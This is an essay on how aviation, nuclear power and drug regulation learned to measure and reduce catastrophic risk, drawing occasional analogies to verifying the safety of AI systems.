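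From 1958 onwards, jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines. In 1985 US regulators began to let twin-engined airliners fly up to two hours from the nearest airport if their engines shut down no more than about once in 20,000 hours. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and 8 in 1970, although airlines flew more than twice as many miles in 1970. Jets contributed to this decline, but radar and air traffic control also improved in the same years.

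In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. By a commonly quoted count, large airliners worldwide had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the requirement and about two a year afterwards. From 1996, a version with a built-in terrain map gave earlier warnings, and it became compulsory in the United States by 2005.

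Collision warnings took longer. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, but until the end of 1993 not all US airliners had to carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Estimates of how much these systems reduce the risk of collision come mostly from simulated encounters.

The TWA crash also led to confidential reporting. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report this way. The effect on accidents is hard to measure, since a rise in reports might mean that flying has become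 more dangerous or just that pilots are more willing to report mistakes.

Crew training changed after a United flight ran out of fuel near Portland in 1978 while the captain worked on a landing-gear fault. His crew had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. In 1981 United began training captains to listen and junior officers to speak up, and other airlines followed. Reviews of this training have found that it changes attitudes and behaviour, but have not clearly linked it to fewer accidents.

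Some European airlines were analysing data from routine flights by the 1970s, and the FAA began to promote the practice in 1995. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (Higgins) explains that analysts can see that approaches to a particular runway are getting too fast or badly lined up before anyone crashes there. US airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. The team combined such data with pilots' reports, and its members agreed not to compete on safety. It aimed to cut the US fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, and later reported that fatality risk had fallen by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. That is a decline of about 16 percent a year, roughly twice the worldwide rate. It is the most impressive figure for any of these measures, but the team evaluated its own results, and a few bad years in the 1990s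 made its starting point unusually high.

### What the series cannot show

Most of these changes overlapped, so their effects can't be separated using accident rates alone. Ground-proximity warnings are a partial exception because they target a single kind of accident. Even a large and sudden change may not visibly affect the accident rate. In 1978 the US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes, and critics feared that airlines would spend less on safety. The economist Nancy Rose extended the 1955–77 trend in accident rates to 1986, and the actual rates were close to it or slightly below, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Deregulation may have done no harm, or something else may have offset the harm.

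Deaths are also so rare that the total varies widely from year to year. The US total was 1 in 1980 and 526 in 1985. *The Mother Metric?* (Barnett, 2004) compared seven large US airlines over 20 years and 83 million domestic flights. Their accidents were equivalent to 6.4 crashes that killed everyone aboard. US Airways had 2.46 of these and Southwest none, but Barnett concluded that chance could easily explain the differences. If the attacks of September 2001 are included, the risk of death on US domestic jets rose from 1 in 15 million flights in the 1990s to 1 in 10 million in 2000–04 (Barnett, 2005), but it fell if they are excluded.

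Nobody can verify that a system's risk of failure is very low until it has been used a great many times. If n flights pass without a crash, we can be 95 percent confident only that the risk of a crash is below about 3/n per flight. Showing that the risk is below one in ten million takes 30 million flights without a crash, or about nine months of flying by all the world's airlines combined. An AI developer who wanted the same assurance about disasters would need 30 million uses without one, in conditions like those the system will face later.

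### The 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The MAX was a new version of the 737, which first flew in 1967. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software to push it back down. The company first intended the software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Pilots' manuals did not describe the software, which relied on a single sensor. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

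This closely resembles the pattern Sibly and Walker found in bridges, where designers extend a method beyond the conditions that made it safe. The response was slow. After the Indonesian crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing made the software compare two sensors and limited what the software could do.

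The two 737 MAX crashes are hard to see in the worldwide series because the MAX was a small part of the world's traffic. It had made well under a million flights, so its fatal accident rate was more than ten times the recent average. The crashes don't appear in the record of the safest countries. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three tiers by their safety record, and Indonesia and Ethiopia, whose airlines operated the flights, are both in the third. The crashes therefore count against those countries, even though they resulted from a design error that an American manufacturer made and an American regulator approved.

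### The accidents of 2025

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. An Air India 787 crashed on 12 June, killing 241 people on board and 19 others, according to Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026). Indian investigators reported in July that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to cut-off seconds after take-off.

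The Washington collision is the more troubling of the two for a field that relies on its data. The National Transportation Safety Board found that in roughly the previous three years, helicopters and airliners near that airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically on 85 occasions. The records existed before the collision, but nobody had used them to move the helicopter route. The airliner's collision-warning system gives no instructions to climb or descend when the plane is as close to the ground as this one was.

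The two main international counts differ on whether fatal accidents rose or fell in 2025. IATA (2026) counted eight, up from seven in 2024. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted four, down from ten, because it includes only scheduled flights. ICAO put deaths at 78 per billion passengers, or about 1 in 12.8 million. The rate would have been about 1 in 20 million if the long trend had continued from 2018–22, and about 1 in 39 million without the Air India crash.

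A single year therefore can't show whether the decline has stopped. Cirium, a consultancy, puts the risk at one passenger in 27 million for the five years to 2024, which is better than the trend. IATA's five-year averages are less encouraging. They improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, a pace at which the accident rate halves every 13 years.

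### Dating aviation

In 1908, a passenger on a demonstration flight with Orville Wright became the first person to die in an aeroplane crash.

| Maturity marker | When aviation reached it | Years after 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | First death, 1908 | 0 |
| Failure predictable before building | Metal fatigue, from the mid-1950s; software and pilots together, still not reliably in 2018 | about 47 for fatigue |
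| Binding standard | US federal law, 1926; international airworthiness standards, 1949 | 18 to 41 |
| Independent investigation or inspection | US Air Safety Board, 1938, abolished in 1940; National Transportation Safety Board, 1967, fully independent from 1975 | 30, or 59 to 67 |
| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Arguably since the mid-1990s, except for the 737 MAX | about 87 |

Based on these dates, aviation safety took almost 90 years to mature, compared with 125 to 130 for bridges. Aviation had binding rules early, decades before engineers could predict some of the failures the rules were meant to prevent, whereas for boilers the research came before the rules.

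The discovery lag for a particular hazard was often short. Investigators at Farnborough took less than a year to explain the Comet crashes. The adoption lag continues in much of the world. According to MIT News, deaths per boarding in 2018–22 were 36.5 times as high in the third tier of countries as in the first, even though third-tier countries could copy much of what the others had learned. International rules also require governments to investigate accidents and report their findings, but IATA found that they had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, the figure was only 19 percent.

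## What risk calculations achieved in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers can't measure safety by counting accidents, as airlines do, because the accident that worries them most, a meltdown, in which the fuel in a reactor's core overheats and melts, is too rare. By the same rule as for crash-free flights, showing that a reactor melts down less than once in 20,000 years of operation would take about 60,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, so this would take roughly 140 years.

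Nuclear engineers tried to calculate the risk of accidents using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a system will fail by combining the probabilities of the component failures and human errors that lead to failure. The industry's experience with this method is good evidence on whether a field can learn about its disasters before they happen.

### The worst credible accident

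A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the radioactive fragments keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. At first this heat is a few percent of full power, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. Molten fuel can release large amounts of radioactivity.

The first safeguard was distance. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, set up a safety committee led by the physicist Edward Teller. The committee proposed keeping people away from a reactor to a distance, in miles, of

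R = 0.01 √P

where P is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles. A large modern reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17. The rule soon proved unworkable even at the remote Hanford weapons site, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975.

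Designers instead chose a "maximum credible accident", typically the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and built the plant to survive it. They also added layers of defence, including metal tubes around the fuel, a thick steel vessel, emergency cooling and a sealed containment building, so that a large release required several failures. Nobody calculated the odds because, as McCullough, Mills and Teller explained, there had been essentially no serious reactor accidents to learn from. Engineers treated a loss of outside electricity as credible and a meteor strike as not credible, and used their judgment for everything in between.

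In 1957 Congress was deciding how to insure the new nuclear industry and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory's study, known as WASH-740, estimated that the worst case would be up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely this was and reported odds of around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the ...", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some experts refused to give a number because it would suggest that the odds could be calculated.

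A 1965 update considered larger reactors and estimated that an accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The AEC hired a company to estimate the probability of such an accident, and its estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lowest estimate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. AEC staff did not believe this, and the agency did not publish the update.

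F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority argued in 1967 that there was no logical place to divide credible accidents from incredible ones. Engineers who design for one worst case may also neglect smaller accidents that happen far more often. He proposed judging a reactor on its whole range of possible accidents. He drew a graph that limited how often an accident could happen according to how much radioactivity it released, and larger releases had to be much rarer. Beattie (1975) calculated that if a reactor stayed within Farmer's limit, the risk to even the most exposed member of the public would be negligible.

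### Fault trees and event trees

Farmer's proposal needed probabilities that nobody could yet calculate. In 1953, statisticians at General Electric, which ran Hanford, had tried to calculate such probabilities by treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Within eight months they realised they could not get realistic figures, partly because the statisticians and the reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. In the 1960s nuclear engineers borrowed a better tool, the fault tree, from the Minuteman missile programme.

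A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both send water through the same valve. The system fails if both pumps fail or if the valve fails. When all of several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. When any one of them is enough, the analyst adds them, which is almost exact for small numbers. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the valve fails 1 time in 10,000, the probability that the system fails is

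0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

This assumes that the pumps fail independently. But the same crew may maintain both pumps and make the same mistake on each. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause like this, the probability of losing both pumps is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

This is 11 times the earlier figure of 0.0001, and the probability that the whole system fails is now about six times as high.

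An event tree works forwards. It begins with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) includes this sequence for the Surry plant in Virginia:

1. The plant loses outside electricity, which happens about 0.2 times a year.
2. The backup pumps that help carry heat away from the reactor fail, with a probability of 0.00015.
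3. Outside power does not return within about an hour, with a probability of 0.2.

The core melts if all three happen, and the frequency is

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

or about once in 170,000 years. The second step contains a shared cause. When outside power is available, the backup pumps fail with a probability of only 0.00004. Without it, some of them need electricity from a diesel generator that two reactors share and that can supply only one of them. An analyst who overlooked this and used 0.00004 would have put the frequency at about a quarter of the study's figure.

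### The 1975 study and its critics

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished 1965 update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. The Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about $4 million.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, the chance of a meltdown would be 1 in 200 each year. Many engineers had expected meltdowns to be rarer, but the team also found that most would kill few people or nobody. The summary made the risk sound remote by comparing reactors to meteorites, which were about as likely as 100 reactors to kill 1,000 people in a given year.

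The more useful results were about particular weaknesses. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. At Surry, the team estimated that small leaks, from holes between half an inch and two inches across, would melt the core about seven times as often as large breaks. It also found a weakness in a pair of valves that kept high-pressure water out of low-pressure pipes. If one valve failed, nobody would notice, and if the second then failed, the low-pressure pipes would burst outside the containment building. Testing the valves every month would make this about 20 times less likely, and within three years the affected plants had dealt with the problem.

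After complaints in Congress that the study sounded too certain, the NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were thin, some statistics were wrong, and the study had not dealt adequately with failures that share a cause. They also doubted that fires added as little to the risk as the study claimed. In 1975 a single fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama had affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

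The panel also raised a more basic difficulty, that nobody can prove a fault tree includes every way a system can fail. A reliability index for a bridge has the same weakness.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, disagreed about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study underestimated the risk by a factor of four at most, and probably overestimated it. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

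### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started but delivered no water for eight minutes, because workers had left valves closed on both backup lines after a test. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators assumed that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

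Emergency pumps started automatically and could have kept the core covered. But the operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, which was rising even though the system was losing water. They had been trained not to let this tank fill, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the public received only very small doses of radiation.

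The study had anticipated much of this. It had identified small leaks and human error as important risks and predicted that a meltdown need not cause a large release. But it included no accident sequence in which operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed, and the reactor it analysed at Surry had a different design. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error.

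A more specific warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open there, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so the core survived. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the company should tell operators not to cut back the emergency pumps too early. His colleagues were still discussing possible side effects when Three Mile Island melted down 13 months later, and the operators at Three Mile Island had not received the warning.

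Before Three Mile Island, the risk calculation had shown what type of accident to worry about, and the incident at Davis-Besse had shown exactly how operators could make it worse. The danger was already known, but nobody was responsible for getting the lesson to every control room. Much the same had happened in aviation in 1974, when TWA's pilots never heard about the United crew's narrow escape.

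### What changed afterwards

A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reported on the Three Mile Island accident in October 1979. It found that the operators' errors had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but that poor training, unclear procedures, badly designed control rooms and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse had contributed to those errors. It thought the industry and the NRC had focused too much on equipment and too little on people. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, which Congress never agreed to, and it told the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence.

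The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO inspects and grades each US plant about every two years. It shares each grade with the heads of other utilities but not with the public. A good grade can lower a plant's insurance costs. INPO also collects reports of malfunctions and sends the lessons to every plant, which nobody had done with Davis-Besse. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could shut down the others. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to INPO.

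Regulators adopted risk calculations more slowly. The 1975 study had identified the loss of all AC power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988. In 1990 it published NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants that used 15 more years of data and gave much more attention to uncertainty. The NRC also commissioned a peer review of the draft, because Lewis and colleagues had found the peer review of the 1975 study inadequate. Bartel reports that the results were similar to those of 1975 but showed somewhat safer plants. In a 1995 policy statement, 28 years after Farmer's proposal, the NRC said it should use probabilistic risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside the older rules and layers of defence.

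Davis-Besse also showed a danger of relying on risk calculations. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in the lid of the plant's reactor vessel and wanted to inspect it by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until February, partly because calculations indicated that the added risk was small. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The calculations had covered cracks but not a hole of this kind.

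### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about one meltdown so far. The actual number depends on what we count.

| What counts | Number | Rate over 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
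| Reactors severely damaged, counting three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactors with any melted fuel, including small and early ones | 10 or more | 1 in 2,000 or worse |

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent range runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000, which includes the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. But if that were the true rate, the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 8 percent. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, now looks much too confident in concluding from experience up to then that the study could not have underestimated the risk.

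The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Rasmussen's team, which studied two American reactors and did not claim to cover the world. American reactors have had one meltdown, in 1979, and have now run for slightly under 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's figure were right, the chance of at least one meltdown by now would be about 22 percent. The chance of one by 1979, after little more than 400 reactor-years, would have been about 2 percent.

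Defenders of the method point out that nobody had applied it properly to the reactors in the two worst accidents. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators disabled safety systems for a test. The reactor's power could rise as its cooling water boiled, and inserting the control rods could briefly raise it further. Soviet specialists had seen signs of these faults at other plants but had not properly warned the operators. An analyst who knew about the faults could have included them in an event tree.

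At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded a plant prepared for waves of less than 6 metres. The water, another shared cause of failure, disabled most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Defenders of risk calculation can therefore reasonably say that the method would have worked if people had used it and acted on the results.

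Critics reply that a risk assessment is useful only if it describes how people really run plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that analysts assume in these studies that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Analysts at the time would also have struggled to estimate how likely operators were to disable safety systems for a test, or managers were to set aside an inconvenient calculation. Most assessments before Fukushima covered one reactor at a time, so they left out the possibility that one flood could damage several.

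The valves at Surry and the small leaks are good evidence that the method can find weaknesses before anyone is hurt, and the accidents don't change that. But the accidents do make it hard to accept the overall figure as a measure of real risk. It is better to treat it as the risk from the failures that analysts thought of, which is probably lower than the true risk. Alignment researchers can't yet calculate even this, because they don't have a list of the ways a neural network can fail and don't know how often each failure happens.

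### Rewriting the rules

The United States is now revising its nuclear rules to speed up licensing. A 2019 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules for new reactor designs that make more use of risk calculations. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and until November 2026 to finish a broad revision of its regulations. When a lapse in funding stopped most of the NRC's work in autumn 2025, the agency kept working on what the order required.

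The order presents the NRC as too cautious and says that only two reactors it has approved since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Supporters can cite the decades without another American meltdown as evidence that some of the rules are unnecessary, but the hole at Davis-Besse was found in those decades. The order also tells the agency to concentrate on credible and realistic risks. Someone still has to decide which risks are credible, a problem Farmer raised in 1967.

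### Dating nuclear power

The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, and its builders had already fitted emergency control rods.

| Maturity marker | When nuclear power reached it | Years after 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | First reactor, 1942 | 0 |
| Failure predictable before building | Reactor Safety Study, 1975, for the failures it included | about 33 |
| Binding standard | US rules on reactor sites, 1962, and general design, 1971 | 20 to 29 |
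| Independent investigation or inspection | NRC, separate from the AEC, 1975 | 33 |
| Low harm, sustained while designs change | American plants since 1979, but with few changes of design | not clearly reached |

Nuclear power reached the first four markers in about 33 years, much faster than bridges and somewhat faster than aviation, partly because governments feared a disaster before one happened and paid for research into it. The study that did most to make failures predictable took only 70 person-years. For much of the time before it, officials doubted that anyone could do such a calculation or worried about what it would show.

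The fifth marker is harder to judge. American plants have caused very little harm from radiation, but most of them use water-cooled designs from the 1960s and 1970s, which their owners have improved piece by piece. Companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. These have far less operating experience, so the failure rates in their fault trees will be much less certain.

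## What clinical trials and side-effect reports achieved in drug safety

Drug researchers give a new drug to one group of patients, withhold it from a similar group, and compare the results. Engineers can't run a comparable experiment on nuclear reactors, because nobody can build a hundred of them, change half and count how many melt down. Once a drug is on sale, doctors report side effects that the trials were too small to find. Trials can show what a drug does even if nobody knows how it works. This makes drug safety especially relevant to alignment, because AI developers can't explain in detail how their systems work either.

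### A medicine tested for flavour

Sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to cure bacterial infections, came as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, and its laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and the mixture, sold as Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn (Akst, 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

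The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the elixir, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not illegal, so the FDA acted on the grounds that the label was false. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none.

This hazard had already been discovered, since several medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Ballentine adds that a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger.

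A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill's rules on drugs and passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

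### Streptomycin and the sealed envelopes

Doctors traditionally judged a treatment by whether their patients got better. This was unreliable for tuberculosis of the lungs, because some patients recover without treatment. From about 1925, many doctors treated the disease with a gold compound called sanocrysin. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes how a team in Detroit tested sanocrysin in 1931. The team matched 24 patients in pairs, split them into two groups and flipped a coin to decide which group got the drug. The group that did not get it did better.

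The idea of comparing similar groups is much older. *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes a letter the poet Petrarch wrote in 1364. It reports a physician's view that if half of a thousand similar patients avoided doctors, that half would do better. In 1747 James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy on twelve sailors, but the navy was slow to adopt the one that worked.

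It is harder to make sure the groups really are similar. Suppose a drug does nothing, and half the patients are mildly ill, with a 10 percent chance of dying, while the other half are severely ill, with a 40 percent chance. Doctors who want to give the drug to people it might save put 70 percent of the mild cases in the treated group and 70 percent of the severe cases in the other. The death rates are then

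treated: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

untreated: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%

The useless drug seems to prevent more than a third of the deaths.

Researchers tried to make treated and untreated groups comparable by alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. But a doctor who knows that the next patient will go untreated can choose who that patient is. In a British trial of a serum for pneumonia in the early 1930s, doctors put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting serum on them, according to Matthews (2026). The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the results, and his report was so critical that the Medical Research Council (MRC), which had organised the trial, kept it secret even from the doctors involved.

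Hill helped design the MRC's trial of streptomycin, a new antibiotic, which admitted its first patients in 1947. Britain could afford only a small supply, so most patients would have gone without it anyway. The trial took people aged 15 to 30 with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. Hill used random numbers to order the treatments and put each assignment in a numbered, sealed envelope. Staff at a central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient, so nobody could choose patients to suit the treatment. The specialists who judged the X-rays did not know who had received the drug.

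In the MRC streptomycin trial, 4 of the 55 patients who received streptomycin and bed rest died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who received only bed rest. Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, calculates that a useless drug would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 trials. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004) gives 15 deaths in the bed-rest group. Crofton worked on the trial, but Armitage's ratio of the two death rates fits only 14.

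The benefit faded as the bacteria became resistant. After a year, 12 patients had died in the streptomycin group and 24 in the other. The MRC then tried streptomycin with a second drug, and resistance developed in at most 9 percent of those patients, compared with 70 percent on streptomycin alone (Kerantzas and Jacobs 2017, *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*). By 1964 Crofton and his colleagues in Edinburgh were reporting 100 percent cure rates with drug combinations, but for several years other specialists did not believe them.

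Random allocation solved two problems that expert judgement could not. It stopped doctors from steering patients towards a particular treatment, which was Hill's main reason for using it. It also dealt with differences between patients that nobody had thought of. An expert can match patients by age or severity but not by an unknown trait that affects survival. Random allocation makes patients with such a trait equally likely to end up in either group. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. The statistician Ronald Fisher had explained this in the 1920s and 1930s, but Matthews argues that Hill never fully appreciated it.

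Randomised controlled trials are not always necessary. When the MRC tested the drug on tuberculous meningitis, it used no untreated group, because the disease had killed nearly everyone who caught it and any survivor was evidence that the drug worked. Randomisation matters most when a drug has a modest effect on an illness with an uncertain course, as most drugs for heart disease and cancer do.

### Thalidomide

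The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide-Revisited*, researchers had confirmed its safety only in rodents. A single tablet taken between about days 20 and 36 of pregnancy could stop a baby's limbs from developing properly. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children.

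Doctors discovered the harm thalidomide caused from their own patients. In December 1960 a British doctor wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in adults who had taken the drug for a long time. During 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the drug to birth defects. Lenz had asked the mothers of affected babies what they took while pregnant. He warned the manufacturer in mid-November, and it withdrew the drug in Germany before the end of the month.

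The defect thalidomide typically caused, in which hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk, is otherwise extremely rare, so a few cases were enough to alarm a doctor. Even so, the drug stayed on sale for four years. If it had slightly increased the rate of a common defect instead, it might have stayed on sale much longer.

The FDA received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960 and gave it to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She found the evidence of safety inadequate. Each time the 60-day review period was nearly over, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the period. After she read a letter about nerve damage from the drug, she also asked for evidence that it would not harm a fetus. The company had none and withdrew the application in March 1962.

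Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she protected people from them by refusing to accept weak evidence. The protection was incomplete, because the company had already legally given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients. The FDA later counted 17 affected American births, some of them due to tablets from abroad.

Congress amended the law in October 1962. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they could not sell it until the FDA explicitly approved it. They also had to tell the FDA before testing a drug on people, obtain the consent of most of those people, and report side effects after approval. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective, including many that doctors had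 been prescribing for decades.

In 1963 Britain, where thalidomide had been on sale since 1958, set up a committee to review new drugs, and in 1964 it started the Yellow Card scheme. Doctors fill in a yellow card when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, and officials look for reactions that are reported repeatedly for the same drug. The officials can't calculate how common a reaction is, because doctors report only a small fraction of cases. Doctors also tend to report reactions they already suspect. Few connected the heart drug practolol with eye damage until an eye specialist described it in 1975, and then they sent in hundreds of reports.

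### The modern sequence

Drug companies now test a new drug in stages.

| Stage | People involved | What researchers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests, usually in two species | None | Which doses are poisonous, which organs they damage, whether they harm a fetus |
| Phase 1 | About 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | Which doses people can tolerate |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose |
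| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients, usually in randomised trials | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing drug, and its common side effects |
| Monitoring after approval | Everyone who takes the drug | Rare or slow side effects |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials reaches the market. Companies abandon some of the others for commercial reasons, but most turn out to be ineffective or too harmful, even though they passed animal tests and specialists thought them worth the money. Experts are poor at predicting which drugs will succeed, and this is the main reason for requiring trials.

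### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Suppose a drug causes some harm in a fraction p of patients. The chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

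p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a certain harm, we can be 95 percent confident only that the harm affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. This calculation uses what statisticians call the rule of three, which we also used earlier for crash-free flights and reactors without meltdowns. A drug that kills 1 in 5,000 would probably pass such a trial, and if ten million people then took it, about 2,000 would die.

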